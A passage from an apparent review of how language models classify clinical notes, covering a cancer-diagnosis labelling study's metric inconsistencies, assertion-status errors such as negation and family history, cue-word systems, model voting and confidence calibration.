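$$1-F_{\text{weighted}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{FP_k+FN_k}{n_k+p_k}\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\left(FP_k+FN_k\right)\;\le\;2(1-A)$$

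Each wrong answer creates one false negative and at most one false positive, so a weighted F1 can never be lower than $2A-1$, where $A$ is the accuracy. With an accuracy of 88.9% on code descriptions, GPT-3.5 would have a weighted F1 of at least 77.8%, but the table lists 61.6%.

The researchers mention "sample weights", so they may instead have counted each entry once for every patient who had it, calculated an F1 for each category, and then averaged the categories equally. This would explain GPT-3.5's low score if the model did very badly in one or two small categories. It would also mean that the accuracy and F1 columns are based on different counts, since each distinct entry is counted only once for accuracy.

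### Counting entries or counting patients

The choice matters because some wordings are far more common than others:

| Category | Distinct entries | Patients | Patients per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 3 | 304 | 101 |
| Breast | 23 | 539 | 23 |
| Lung or thoracic | 67 | 516 | 7.7 |
| Benign | 32 | 178 | 5.6 |
| Metastasis | 94 | 466 | 5.0 |
| Head and neck | 133 | 485 | 3.6 |
| Central nervous system | 77 | 155 | 2.0 |
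| Unknown | 35 | 46 | 1.3 |

Breast and prostate cancer together account for 24% of the patients but only 3% of the distinct entries. A model that got all 26 of those entries wrong would lose about 3 percentage points of accuracy but mislabel 843 patients. The "Unknown" category has more entries than breast cancer but fewer than a tenth as many patients, so how a model handles vague entries affects the accuracy figure more than how it handles breast cancer.

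In the preprint's abstract, Hashtarkhani and colleagues reported that BioBERT had an accuracy of 90.7% on code descriptions and a "weighted accuracy" of 94.6%. The abstract doesn't define the second figure, but it was probably weighted by the number of patients with each description. If so, BioBERT got 9.3% of the descriptions wrong but mislabelled only 5.4% of the patients, or about 150 of the roughly 2,700 who had codes, because most of its mistakes were on uncommon descriptions.

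The published article replaced weighted accuracy with F1. The same model's labels therefore produced scores of 91%, 95% and 84%, which can all be correct. A researcher who wants to know how many patients in this dataset have the wrong label needs the patient count. The score per entry is more useful to someone planning to use the model on new records, which will contain new wordings. The average over categories is the most informative of these figures for rare cancers, but it doesn't identify which ones the model missed.

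The two counts are probably closer for free text, since the 436 entries came from 720 patients, an average of fewer than two patients per entry. The preprint's abstract has no weighted accuracy for free text.

### Why the models and the oncologists disagreed

The article lists each model's two most common errors in each format:

| Model | Code descriptions: correct category → model's answer | Free text: correct category → model's answer |
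|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Benign → central nervous system (13); benign → soft tissue (3) | Metastasis → central nervous system (14); metastasis → unknown (10) |
| GPT-4o | Benign → central nervous system (10); benign → soft tissue (2) | Metastasis → lung or thoracic (14); unknown → breast (9) |
| Gemini 1.5 | Skin → head and neck (11); benign → central nervous system (10) | Metastasis → lung or thoracic (25); gastrointestinal → genitourinary (20) |
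| Llama 3.2 | Breast → gynecologic (8); hematologic → head and neck (6) | Metastasis → central nervous system (12); unknown → head and neck (10) |
| BioBERT | Benign → central nervous system (6); head and neck → skin (2) | Unknown → metastasis (6); unknown → lung or thoracic (5) |

In 15 of these 20 patterns, the correct answer was "Benign", "Metastasis" or "Unknown". Those categories contain about a fifth of the distinct entries but account for about three quarters of the listed errors. They are also the ones the oncologists defined without regard to location, so a model that looks only for a body part will often get them wrong.

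#### Metastases

The oncologists treated metastasis as a category of its own, whatever organs were involved, so the correct answer for an invented entry such as "lung cancer, brain mets" (metastases) is "Metastasis". But the prompt didn't include that rule. Its instruction was to choose the closest category when several overlap, and lung cancer is a defensible choice. A model that gives this answer has interpreted the entry correctly but applied a different rule. The same is true of a model that labels the metastatic oesophageal cancer quoted earlier as gastrointestinal.

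The missing rule is probably not the whole explanation. The models received the same prompt for code descriptions, but metastasis is not among the most common errors there. The official descriptions call a metastasis a "secondary malignant neoplasm", which is hard to miss. Staff filling in a form are less consistent, and Hashtarkhani and colleagues note that some diagnoses in this category did not explicitly mention spread. The oncologists must have inferred it, perhaps from experience of what their department treats. A model given only the entry may be unable to reach the same label.

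Mistaking a breast cancer that has spread to the brain for a tumour that began there would be a real misreading. Some of the 14 metastases that GPT-3.5 assigned to the central nervous system may be errors of this kind. The researchers don't list the entries, so readers can't tell these errors from cases where the model lacked the rule.

Diagnostics World News (2025) reports a specialist's view that ICD codes are "completely inadequate" for working out where a metastatic cancer started. The origin matters for treatment because different cancers respond differently to radiation, and a wrong choice can lead to complications such as radiation necrosis, the death of tissue from the treatment. The study's single "Metastasis" label also discards the origin, so even a model with a perfect score would put metastatic breast cancer and metastatic oesophageal cancer together. That may be reasonable for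 predicting missed sessions, but it isn't enough for planning treatment.

#### Benign tumours

Every model except Llama often labelled benign tumours as central nervous system tumours. One of the article's sample code descriptions is "Benign neoplasm of cerebral meninges", a growth in the membranes around the brain. In the ordinary sense of the words, it fits both categories, but the prompt contained a rule for this case, so a prompted model that answers "Central Nervous System" has failed to follow a clear instruction.

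Other benign entries are harder. Many don't contain the word "benign", according to Hashtarkhani and colleagues. Labelling "acoustic neuroma" correctly, for instance, requires knowing that this tumour of the hearing nerve is benign. An error there comes from lacking that medical knowledge or failing to use it, so better instructions might help less.

These errors also show that a model can score well overall while mislabelling many benign entries. GPT-4o was 90.8% accurate on code descriptions, but it mislabelled at least 12 benign ones. The whole dataset has only 32 benign entries, including free text, so GPT-4o's recall for benign code descriptions was at most 63%. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives a recall of at most 50%, compared with an accuracy of 88.9% on all code descriptions.

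#### Entries with too little information

Some free-text entries are a single word, such as "right" or "pelvis". The oncologists labelled these "Unknown", but the models often assigned them a type of cancer. GPT-4o classified nine "Unknown" entries as breast cancer.

The word "right" matches no category, so the instructions clearly called for "Unknown", and any type of cancer is a guess. "Pelvis" is less clear because gynecologic, genitourinary and gastrointestinal cancers can all occur there. A model could follow the prompt's instruction to pick the closest category when several overlap and still be wrong by the oncologists' standard. The researchers suggest confidence thresholds and human review for such cases, which would let a model abstain instead of guessing.

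#### Plain mistakes

A few of the listed errors don't involve the special categories. Llama labelled eight breast cancer descriptions as gynecologic, although breast cancer had its own category. If those eight were typical breast entries, they would cover nearly 190 patients. Gemini put 20 gastrointestinal entries under genitourinary. It also confused skin cancer with head and neck cancer, which is easier to understand because a skin cancer on the face is also on the head.

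Hashtarkhani and colleagues also found that BioBERT had particular difficulty with abbreviations and with entries that mention several conditions. The "RMT" in "Left RMT" probably refers to the retromolar trigone, the area behind the last lower molar, which would make it a head and neck cancer. A reader who doesn't know the abbreviation can tell only that the site is on the left.

### What the article leaves unclear

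The most serious gap is that Hashtarkhani and colleagues do not state which labelled entries they used to train BioBERT, or how many. They do state that they trained it for three epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of eight.

The confidence intervals offer a clue. For an accuracy $A$ measured on $n$ entries, the interval extends roughly this far on each side:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

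For BioBERT on code descriptions, $A$ is 0.908. With all 326 descriptions, the formula gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points, which matches the published interval of 87.7 to 93.9. If the team had held back a fifth of the descriptions for testing, the margin would have been about 7 points. The free-text interval also matches the formula's result for the full set of 436 entries. BioBERT's scores therefore seem to cover every entry, with no separate test set.

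This could be harmless, since the team may have trained BioBERT on other records or used cross-validation. Cross-validation, the repeated training and testing that Hier and colleagues applied to their encoder, gives every entry a fair score. But if the team trained and tested the model on the same entries, BioBERT's scores are too high and the comparison with GPT-4o is unfair. The code is public, but Hashtarkhani and colleagues share the data only on request.

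The article attributes BioBERT's strong result on code descriptions to its pretraining on biomedical text. The test can't show this, because BioBERT also had task-specific training that the prompted models lacked. A better check would be to fine-tune an ordinary BERT model on the same entries and compare it with BioBERT.

Other problems are contradictions that an editor could have caught:

- **F1 scores.** In the results table and the abstract, GPT-4o leads BioBERT on free text by 71.8 to 61.5. In the discussion and the conclusion, BioBERT leads by 84.2 to 82.2. The 84.2 is BioBERT's score on code descriptions, so someone probably copied it from the wrong column. The 82.2 appears nowhere in the table. The table is more likely to be right, but a reader who skips to the conclusion will come away with the wrong winner.
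- **Error counts.** In the error table, GPT-3.5 labelled 14 metastases as central nervous system tumours. In the text, those 14 cases were unknown entries. The text also puts the typical number of metastases assigned to the lung or central nervous system at 5 to 9, while the counts in the table run from 12 to 25.
- **Number of entries.** The error analysis covers 325 code descriptions and 435 free-text entries, one fewer of each than the rest of the article. This makes almost no difference to the scores.

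The identity of one model is also in doubt. Hashtarkhani and colleagues say they ran a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 through a program called Ollama. But according to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), that release came in sizes of 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion. The earlier Llama 3.1 series did include a 70-billion model. Ollama lists Llama 3.2 in sizes of 1 and 3 billion, and supplies the 3-billion model by default. The team may have used Llama 3.1 and written the wrong version number, or used a model less than a twentieth of the stated size. The Llama scores are hard to interpret without knowing which model produced them.

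Gemini's low scores should also be read with caution. The researchers ran it at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness to the answers and which they describe as suited to creative output. They don't report a temperature for the other models.

### Was the performance good enough?

The preprint's abstract concluded that accuracy levels "are sufficient for administrative tasks". The published abstract is more cautious but covers more uses, saying that performance "appear[s] sufficient for administrative and research use". Neither abstract gives a minimum score for sufficiency, and the published article doesn't compare the models with the hospital's current way of handling these records. Without such a standard, the same conclusion could have followed from a score of 75% or 95%.

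The evidence for administrative use is weak. Hashtarkhani and colleagues argue that high accuracy on code descriptions means the models can support tasks such as billing with little manual input. But the patients behind those descriptions already had ICD codes. The models assigned each description to one of 14 broad categories, whereas a billing department has to get from a note to a specific code. A lookup table with 326 rows could do the models' task without a language model, and the oncologists had in effect made one when they settled the correct answers.

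Research use is more plausible, but the team's later work doesn't rely on uncorrected labels. In *Psychosocial Distress and Radiation Treatment Interruptions in Patients With Cancer* (Hashtarkhani, Brett and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o sorted diagnoses, insurance providers and nurses' notes about patients' distress, and two oncologists reviewed its answers and corrected the mistakes. Accuracy on the nurses' free text was only 48.1%. That task was different, since the notes describe worries and symptoms rather than cancers, but the hospital and model were the same. GPT-4o's 82% accuracy on short diagnosis entries is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other free text.

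The amount of error a study can tolerate also depends on the size of its groups. Kumsa, Brett and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Centralized Health System Data Management and Large Language Model–Based Data Preprocessing*, used the same 14 categories to study missed radiation sessions in 2,130 patients. Only 28 had genitourinary cancer, and 10 of them missed five or more days, one of the study's most striking results. If a model had wrongly added 20 patients who missed no sessions to this group, the share missing five or more days would have fallen from 36% to 21%. Gemini labelled 20 gastrointestinal entries as genitourinary. The same number of errors would hardly change the results for a group of 500.

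The team had labels from both the models and the oncologists for the same patients, so it could have tested its claim about research by running the analysis of missed sessions with each set and comparing the results. If the findings had stayed the same, 82% would have been sufficient for that study, at least at that hospital.

Comparing the two later papers suggests that the category rules may matter as much as the choice of model. Kumsa and colleagues counted 188 patients with metastasis among their 2,130. The 2026 study started with the same 2,130 patients and excluded 177 who had no distress form, but counted 395 with metastasis. At least 207 patients, more than a tenth of those in the later study, must therefore have moved into that category. By comparison, GPT-4o's error rate on distinct code descriptions was about 9%. Oncologists checked the labels both times, and neither paper explains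 the change. The teams may have used different rules for patients with both an original tumour and a metastasis.

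## How do models misread what a note says about a condition?

Clinical notes name many conditions that the patient doesn't have. A doctor may write "no pneumonia", "rule out pneumonia" or "father died of pneumonia", and only the words around "pneumonia" show how it relates to the patient. Researchers call this relation the mention's assertion status, which records whether the condition is present, absent, possible, hypothetical, past or someone else's. A model that finds the right disease but gets its status wrong misclassifies the patient.

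Recent models rarely misread simple negation. In tests, models have made more errors on hedged diagnoses and hypothetical mentions, although most of the results by class come from older models. Some of these classes are so small that a model can get every case in them wrong and still have high overall accuracy.

### Seven common misreadings

The note lines in this table are invented.

| Type of error | Note line | Wrong label | Right label | Likely harm |
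|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No evidence of pulmonary embolism." | Embolism, present | Embolism, absent | A false alert, or a healthy patient in a study of blood clots |
| Uncertainty | "Admit to rule out heart attack." | Heart attack, present | Heart attack, possible | A bill or record for a heart attack that tests may exclude |
| Family history | "Mother had breast cancer at 45." | Breast cancer, present | Breast cancer, someone else's | The patient enters a cancer registry, and her inherited risk goes unrecorded |
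| Past or current illness | "Lymphoma in 2009, cured." | Lymphoma, present | Lymphoma, past | A drug trial turns the patient away for having active cancer |
| Hypothetical mention | "Return if you have signs of a stroke." | Stroke, present | Stroke, hypothetical | Standard discharge advice inflates the count of strokes |
| Ambiguous abbreviation | "Severe MS, valve replacement planned." | Multiple sclerosis | Mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) | A heart patient enters a neurology study |
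| Wrong date | "Stroke in 2019. Atrial fibrillation found today." | Stroke, today | Stroke, 2019 | A study of new strokes counts an old one |

"Rule out" is easy to misread because a small change in wording can reverse its meaning. "Rule out pneumonia" means the doctor suspects pneumonia and wants to check for it, while "pneumonia ruled out" means the check was negative.

The right label can also depend on its purpose. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, studied software that highlights urgent findings in radiology reports at a Taiwanese hospital group. They grouped "R/O pneumonia" (rule out pneumonia) with confirmed findings, since a doctor should see an alert for either. But they grouped a possible stroke with negated findings when the radiologist saw no sign of one and suggested an MRI scan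 "if indicated" to exclude a very recent stroke. A researcher who wants only confirmed cases would exclude both.

Errors about dates often arise from how the text is prepared for the model. De Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, joined each patient's notes into a single document. Their 155 cardiology patients had 1,227 notes, or about eight each. A patient can truthfully deny chest pain at one visit and report it at the next, but in a single document the two statements look contradictory. The researchers found that contradictory information caused some of the errors and suspected that the contradictions came from joining the notes. Their human reviewers' rule was to mark a condition as present when the information conflicted.

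The table doesn't list every type of error. In *MedError*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,187 errors from 4,237 notes into 25 classes. The most common were implied inference, negation and exclusion. Implied inference covers meaning that the note doesn't state outright, as when a reader can tell from a description that the patient needs help getting out of bed. Another class is homonyms, such as "fall", which can mean an accident or a season.

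These counts come from older rule-based and transformer systems, so they don't show how often today's prompted models make each error. The researchers moved those systems to new hospitals and used them to find signs of delirium, falls, daily functioning and social problems. The error classes are also hard to apply. Trained annotators had an agreement ratio of only 0.60 in the first round and 0.68 in the second. GPT-4o, the best of six language models at sorting the errors, had an F1 of 0.505 with 26 classes and 0.637 with 15, so a hospital that wants to know why its model fails will still need people to read the mistakes.

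### Cue words and their scope

NegEx, which Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, detects negation with a list of cue words and no machine learning. ConText, a later extension, also looks for cues about time and about who has the condition. Take the invented line "Denies fever or cough but has pneumonia; father had asthma". A program of this type works in four steps:

1. It finds the conditions in the line: fever, cough, pneumonia and asthma.
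2. It finds the cues. "Denies" signals negation and "father" signals a relative.
3. It works out each cue's scope, meaning the words that the cue affects. "Denies" applies to the words after it until "but" ends its scope.
4. It gives each condition the status of the cue whose scope it falls in. Fever and cough are absent, and the asthma is the father's. Pneumonia falls in no scope, so it gets the default label, present.

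This is fast, and anyone can check why the program chose a label. It works well for negation, which doctors tend to express in a few standard ways.

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) is a set of 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. Stinard's system for answering them uses 122 cue patterns, which extend NegEx and ConText, to label each condition. Stinard, a physician, checked 189 of these labels. For negation, the F1 was 0.970. For "possible", recall was 1.0 but precision was only 0.500, since the rules applied the label to 30 mentions, 15 of them correctly. These scores are for the cue patterns, not a language model. The recall figures may also be too high for ordinary notes, because Stinard chose the sample by the labels that the rules had assigned.

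Most of the errors came from hedging words. In 11 of the 20 wrong labels, the rules marked a condition as possible because a word such as "likely" stood nearby, although Stinard judged the condition to be present. Rules like these fail for several reasons:

- **The cue is about something else.** In "edema, likely due to noncompliance", the swelling is certain and only its cause is in doubt.
- **The phrase has a special meaning in medicine.** "History of heart failure" usually describes a chronic illness that the patient still has. Stinard's rules took it to mean that the heart failure had resolved.
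- **The cue doesn't negate the condition.** A patient with "no change in pneumonia" has pneumonia.
- **The cue is too far away.** Weng and colleagues note that rule-based tools struggle with unusual grammar and with meaning that spans sentences. A heading such as "Family history" may govern a list of diseases several lines long.

More rules can fix some of these cases but may break others. If a programmer removes "likely" from the list of hedging words, the swelling gets the right label, but "likely pneumonia" then counts as confirmed.

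### Assertion results by class

A fine-tuned encoder learns from labelled mentions rather than a list of cues. It can learn that "likely" before a disease means something different from "likely due to" after one if the training examples include both. A prompted model may interpret "history of" in its medical sense without examples, but the prompt has to state any local labelling rules.

Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, compared these approaches on the test set of the 2010 i2b2 challenge, a public competition in reading US hospital notes. Annotators had labelled 12,592 mentions of medical conditions with one of six statuses. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells software that competes with GPT-4o on this task. The scores, which appear to be F1, were:

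| Status | Mentions | GPT-4o, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | BioBERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Absent | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Possible | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 | 0.787 |
| Hypothetical | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 | 0.918 |
| Conditional | 148 | not scored | not scored | 0.590 |
| Someone else's | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Weighted average | 12,592 | 0.901 | 0.962 | 0.957 |

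GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Llama were scored on 12,444 mentions, without the 148 conditional ones.

The company's interest and the test's design are both reasons for caution about the gap between 0.901 and 0.962. The dataset's licence forbids sending its text to cloud services, so the researchers disguised the medical terms in the text they gave GPT-4o. GPT-4o saw one worked example, while the fine-tuned models learned from the challenge's own training set. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the gap may differ for current models.

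Some of the gap probably reflects labelling rules that GPT-4o had no way to learn. When a patient had a prescription for a painkiller to take as needed for pain, the i2b2 annotators labelled the pain "hypothetical". But the prompt defined that status only as a condition in "a hypothetical scenario". A reader given only this definition could reasonably decide that the patient has pain. The gap between GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Llama was largest for this status, at 0.23.

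"Possible" seems to be hard for a different reason. Doctors express varying degrees of doubt, and the label needs a cutoff somewhere in that range. All three models did much worse on it than on "present" or "absent", even the two trained on examples labelled by the same annotators. BioBERT did even worse on "conditional", which covers symptoms that appear only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness when climbing stairs.

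NegEx scored 0.897 for absent conditions, slightly more than GPT-4o. But that figure seems to leave out 616 of the 2,594 mentions of absent conditions, because NegEx's output didn't align with them.

#### What a missed family history costs

Only 131 of the 12,592 mentions are about someone other than the patient. Suppose that a model labels every mention correctly except these, and assigns each relative's illness to the patient. Its loss of accuracy is

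$$\frac{131}{12{,}592} \approx 0.0104$$

or about one percentage point. The model would be 99% accurate with a recall of zero for family history. It would be useless for a study of inherited cancer, and would add false cases to a study of the patients' own cancers.

### What newer models still get wrong

Weng and colleagues tested more recent models on negation. They used 1,200 radiology reports and scored the models on 12 alert words, such as "fracture" and "tumor". Each prompted model received ten examples. The researchers also fine-tuned three encoders on 4,200 labelled reports, including Bio_ClinicalBERT, which had learned from clinical text beforehand. "Symbolic negation" in this table means shorthand such as "(–) metastasis":

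| Model | F1 | Recall, negation in a sentence | Recall, symbolic negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio_ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.937 |

The best setup for each of the three encoders had an F1 between 0.982 and 0.985, so GPT-5.3 came within about 0.01 of models trained on thousands of reports. Gemma 4 did well on ordinary sentences but missed nearly one in five symbolic negations. For a hospital whose radiologists use a lot of shorthand, those misses would matter more than the overall F1.

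These scores are weak evidence of how well models recognize uncertainty. The researchers put suspected and confirmed findings in one class, so a model could treat "possible fracture" as "fracture" without lowering its score. The test reports contained only nine alert words in hedged statements that the model was supposed to filter out.

Negation isn't fully solved in longer notes either, as GPT-5.2's misreadings of the multiple sclerosis notes showed.

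#### When the note contradicts itself

One of the Portuguese notes contains the phrase "nega DM" (the patient denies having diabetes), but it also records long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and an HbA1c of 7%, a blood test result consistent with diabetes. DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral-8x7B classified the patient as not diabetic. GPT-4o mini, Qwen-32B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified the patient as diabetic, the answer de Jesus and colleagues counted as correct.

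A program that relies on cue words would have chosen "absent", as DeepSeek and Mixtral did. That label is correct if the question is about the status of the phrase, but probably wrong if it is about the patient.

The Portuguese study's examples are more useful than its scores, because its models were already old when it appeared in July 2026 and all but GPT-4o mini were compressed to save memory. False positives often came from hypothetical mentions, lists of diagnoses under consideration, and complicated negations, such as a patient who denies any family history of heart disease and then mentions a grandfather's heart attack. Abbreviations also caused errors. Three of the five models missed high blood pressure in a note that gave both the full term and its Portuguese abbreviation, "HAS", even though the prompt also listed the term.

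#### When a language model relies on cue-word labels

Some systems combine both methods, with rules labelling the conditions and a language model reading the labelled list. Stinard's results suggest that this can reduce one type of error and worsen another. Adding assertion labels to the facts given to Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score on negation questions from 66% to 89% but lowered its score on questions about past conditions from 42% to 12%. In one answer, the model took "history of depression" to mean that the depression was over. In another, it attributed a relative's lymphoma to the patient.

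The score for past conditions recovered to 60% when the system also selected facts to suit the type of question. All these percentages are rough, because the answers were scored by a keyword-matching program that agreed with a physician only 54% of the time. The physician also found fault with 56% of the reference answers audited, often because the same cue-word rules had misread the notes.

### Absent findings that count as evidence

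A model can recognise that a finding is absent and still draw the wrong conclusion from that absence. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) looked for this error in five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose a diagnosis from a list, which is closer to making a diagnosis than to classifying a note.

The researchers split each case into separate findings, such as "fever" or "no recent travel", and showed the model different combinations. For each combination $T$, they measured how strongly the model preferred a diagnosis $d$ to its closest rival:

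$$v_d(T) = s_T(d) - \max_{c \neq d} s_T(c)$$

Here $s_T(c)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to option $c$. They then calculated how much findings affect the preference jointly, beyond their separate effects. For two findings $a$ and $b$, this is

$$I_d(a,b) = v_d(\{a,b\}) - v_d(\{a\}) - v_d(\{b\}) + v_d(\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the model sees none of the findings under study. A large positive value means that the pair supports the diagnosis more than the two findings do separately. Often that is good medicine, since fever and a cough together suggest pneumonia more than either does alone.

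Five medical reviewers examined 130 of the strongest effects, which included combinations of up to three findings. They judged 111 to be valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects were among the 20 that a program had flagged because an absent finding increased support for a diagnosis. In some of them, "no recent travel" made the model more confident of asthma or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, though not having travelled is hardly evidence for either.

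The concentration partly reflects the method, because the program had flagged that group as suspicious in advance. Even so, the reviewers accepted 9 of the 20 flagged effects and found nothing invalid among the other 110. The researchers deliberately chose strong effects and included many suspicious ones, so these figures are not error rates. In the full set of cases from which the sample came, misuse of absent findings made up only about 2% of the total strength of all effects.

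A finding can implausibly affect a model's preference for a diagnosis without changing its answer. Skin findings had this effect on the models' preference for inguinal hernia (a bulge in the groin), but removing them did not change the diagnosis. Anyone testing a note classifier can run a simple version of this check by deleting an irrelevant negative statement, such as "no recent travel", and seeing whether the label changes.

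### Combining models that make different mistakes

If models misread different notes, a vote among them should remove many of the errors. Du, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing early detection of cognitive decline in the elderly*, tested this on 1,996 sections of notes from a Boston hospital system, of which 3.5% showed signs of cognitive decline. Only one of the three voting models, GPT-4, was a large language model. The other two, a neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), were trained on local notes.

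GPT-4 made 31 errors, the neural network 23 and XGBoost 22. At least one model was wrong on 63 sections, but all three were wrong on only 2.

A majority vote fails when at least two models are wrong. GPT-4 shared 4 errors with the neural network and 3 with XGBoost, and the two trained models shared 8. Each of these counts includes the 2 errors that all three made, so the number of sections on which the vote fails is

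$$(4-2)+(3-2)+(8-2)+2 = 11$$

That is half as many errors as XGBoost made alone. The vote raised precision from 79.3% to 90.2% and recall from 92.7% to 94.2%.

The errors overlapped much more than they would have by chance. If the two trained models had made their errors independently, they would have shared about $23 \times 22 / 1{,}996 = 0.25$ errors, rather than 8. One reason for the overlap is that some sections are hard. The trained models had also learned from the same labelled notes, which may be why they shared more errors with each other than either did with GPT-4.

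GPT-4 handled negation and ambiguous wording better than the trained models did, but it sometimes read too much into a vague remark and sometimes missed decline despite strong evidence. It also overlooked the significance of some treatments and, like the neural network, occasionally misread test results.

These results support combining different kinds of model rather than several similar ones. If three prompted models make the same mistake, such as misreading an unfamiliar local abbreviation, a vote among them won't correct it. However, Du and colleagues didn't test a vote among prompted models. GPT-4 is also now old, so the size of the gain may differ with newer models. Some patients had notes in both the training and test sets, which could have improved the trained models' results.

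Disagreement between models can be used to select sections for human review, even without a vote. Because the label was yes or no, at least one of the three models was wrong on each of the 61 sections where they disagreed. If a person had reviewed those sections, about 3% of the total, and judged them all correctly, only the 2 errors on which the models agreed would have remained.

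## Can a model tell when it should not decide?

A model can only partly tell when it should not decide. Most models can produce a measure of confidence in a label that may help a hospital separate easy notes from hard ones, but the measure can be badly wrong. In a test on X-ray reports from Taiwan, one classifier reported at least 90% confidence in its answer for every positive case it missed. Human review doesn't fully solve this, because reviewers never see the labels a system accepts automatically, and they often agree with wrong suggestions.

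### Labels that go further than the note

A model over-infers when it assigns a diagnosis based only on a related drug, symptom or body part. Metformin in a medication list suggests diabetes, for example, but doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. A model that labels every patient on metformin as diabetic will usually be right, so its mistakes are easy to overlook.

The prompt makes a large difference. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, the researchers asked Llama 3.3-70B to list the heart and lung symptoms and signs in 93 notes, and changed the prompt in steps:

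| Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Code definitions added, negated findings excluded | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Instruction to make no assumptions added | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Extraction and coding split into two steps | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Two steps, plus a filter that deletes answers containing words such as "possible" or "implied" | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Even with the definitions, the model turned "congested respirations" into a cough because the two can be related. It also reported a fast heartbeat from a heart rate of 90, which is within the usual adult range. Telling it not to assume anything raised precision by only 0.06. The gain was much bigger when the researchers split the task, but that version also included definitions of "symptom" and "sign" and an instruction to ignore numerical results, so it isn't clear which change helped most. The researchers developed the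 prompts on these same 93 notes, which probably inflates the scores of the later prompts.

On 500 new notes, Llama made at least one error in 48, and in 26 of those it reported a finding that wasn't in the note. gpt-oss-120B made at least one error in 23 notes and reported a finding that wasn't there in 4 of them. The most frequent errors still came from blood pressure readings that the models recorded as a sign.

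Whether such an inference is an error depends on the study. One of the 93 notes recorded a blood pressure of 187/105, and Llama reported an elevated reading. Any doctor would agree, but the researchers wanted only findings that the note stated in words. The annotators for *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* instead decided whether each of 29 conditions was present, and they had to infer some conditions from a drug or a laboratory result, so a model that never inferred anything would lose recall. Precision doesn't separate reasonable inferences from inventions. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* points out that precision counts false positives without showing how many of them the text never mentioned.

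A prompt that requires one category encourages over-inference. Given only the word "pelvis", a model that must name a type of cancer can only guess from the body part. An encoder has the same problem, because softmax gives one of the listed categories the highest score even when the text contains no evidence for any of them. Adding an "Unknown" category helps only if the model uses it, which GPT-4o often failed to do in the Knoxville cancer study.

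Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness, because a single answer looks like a decision even when the model does the task badly. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model in the 46-model benchmark had a recall of 100% and a precision of 15%, the same result as answering "yes" every time. The Qwen 2 model of the same size found fewer than 1% of the conditions. Both are tiny models from 2024 that no hospital should use for this task.

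### Absent, not mentioned and cannot tell

A "no" from a model can stand for three different situations. The notes in this table are invented.

| Answer | Note | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | "No history of diabetes." | Record a negative |
| Not mentioned | A note on a broken wrist, with nothing about diabetes | Leave the field empty or check other documents |
| Cannot tell | "Takes metformin, reason not known." | Ask someone who can see the whole record |

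Studies often merge "no", "not mentioned" and "cannot tell". The 46-model benchmark required each model to end its answer with yes or no, and the annotators' labels had only those two values. The Japanese infectious-disease prompt merged only "not mentioned" and "cannot tell". Models also merge answers without being told to, as GPT-4 did with lymph nodes in the UCSF pathology reports.

The difference between "absent" and "not mentioned" hardly matters for billing, since neither produces a code. It matters more to a researcher who needs a comparison group without diabetes, because a note about a wrist that doesn't mention diabetes is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it. If the model records "cannot tell" as "no", nobody will look at the case again.

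"Cannot tell" can have two causes. Either a clinician could settle the question from the note but the model can't, or the note doesn't contain the answer. *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes* gives the example of a patient who clutches their chest but denies any discomfort. A reviewer who sees only that note may be no more able than the model to decide whether the patient has chest pain.

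### What a confidence score measures

To send doubtful cases to a person, a system needs a number that separates them from the rest. Calibration is the match between that number and reality: of all the labels to which a well-calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

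$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,o_b-c_b\,\right|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of predictions, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $c_b$ is their average confidence, and $o_b$ is how often the predicted outcome was true. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

A score used to sort cases must rank them as well as be well calibrated. If 43% of patients have sepsis, a program that gives every patient a score of 43% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which patients to check. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

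There are four common sources of confidence scores:

- Classifier probability is an encoder's softmax output. It compares only the listed categories, so it can be high for a text unlike anything in the training notes.
- Next-word probability is the probability that a prompted model gives to one possible answer, such as "Yes", as the next token in its reply.
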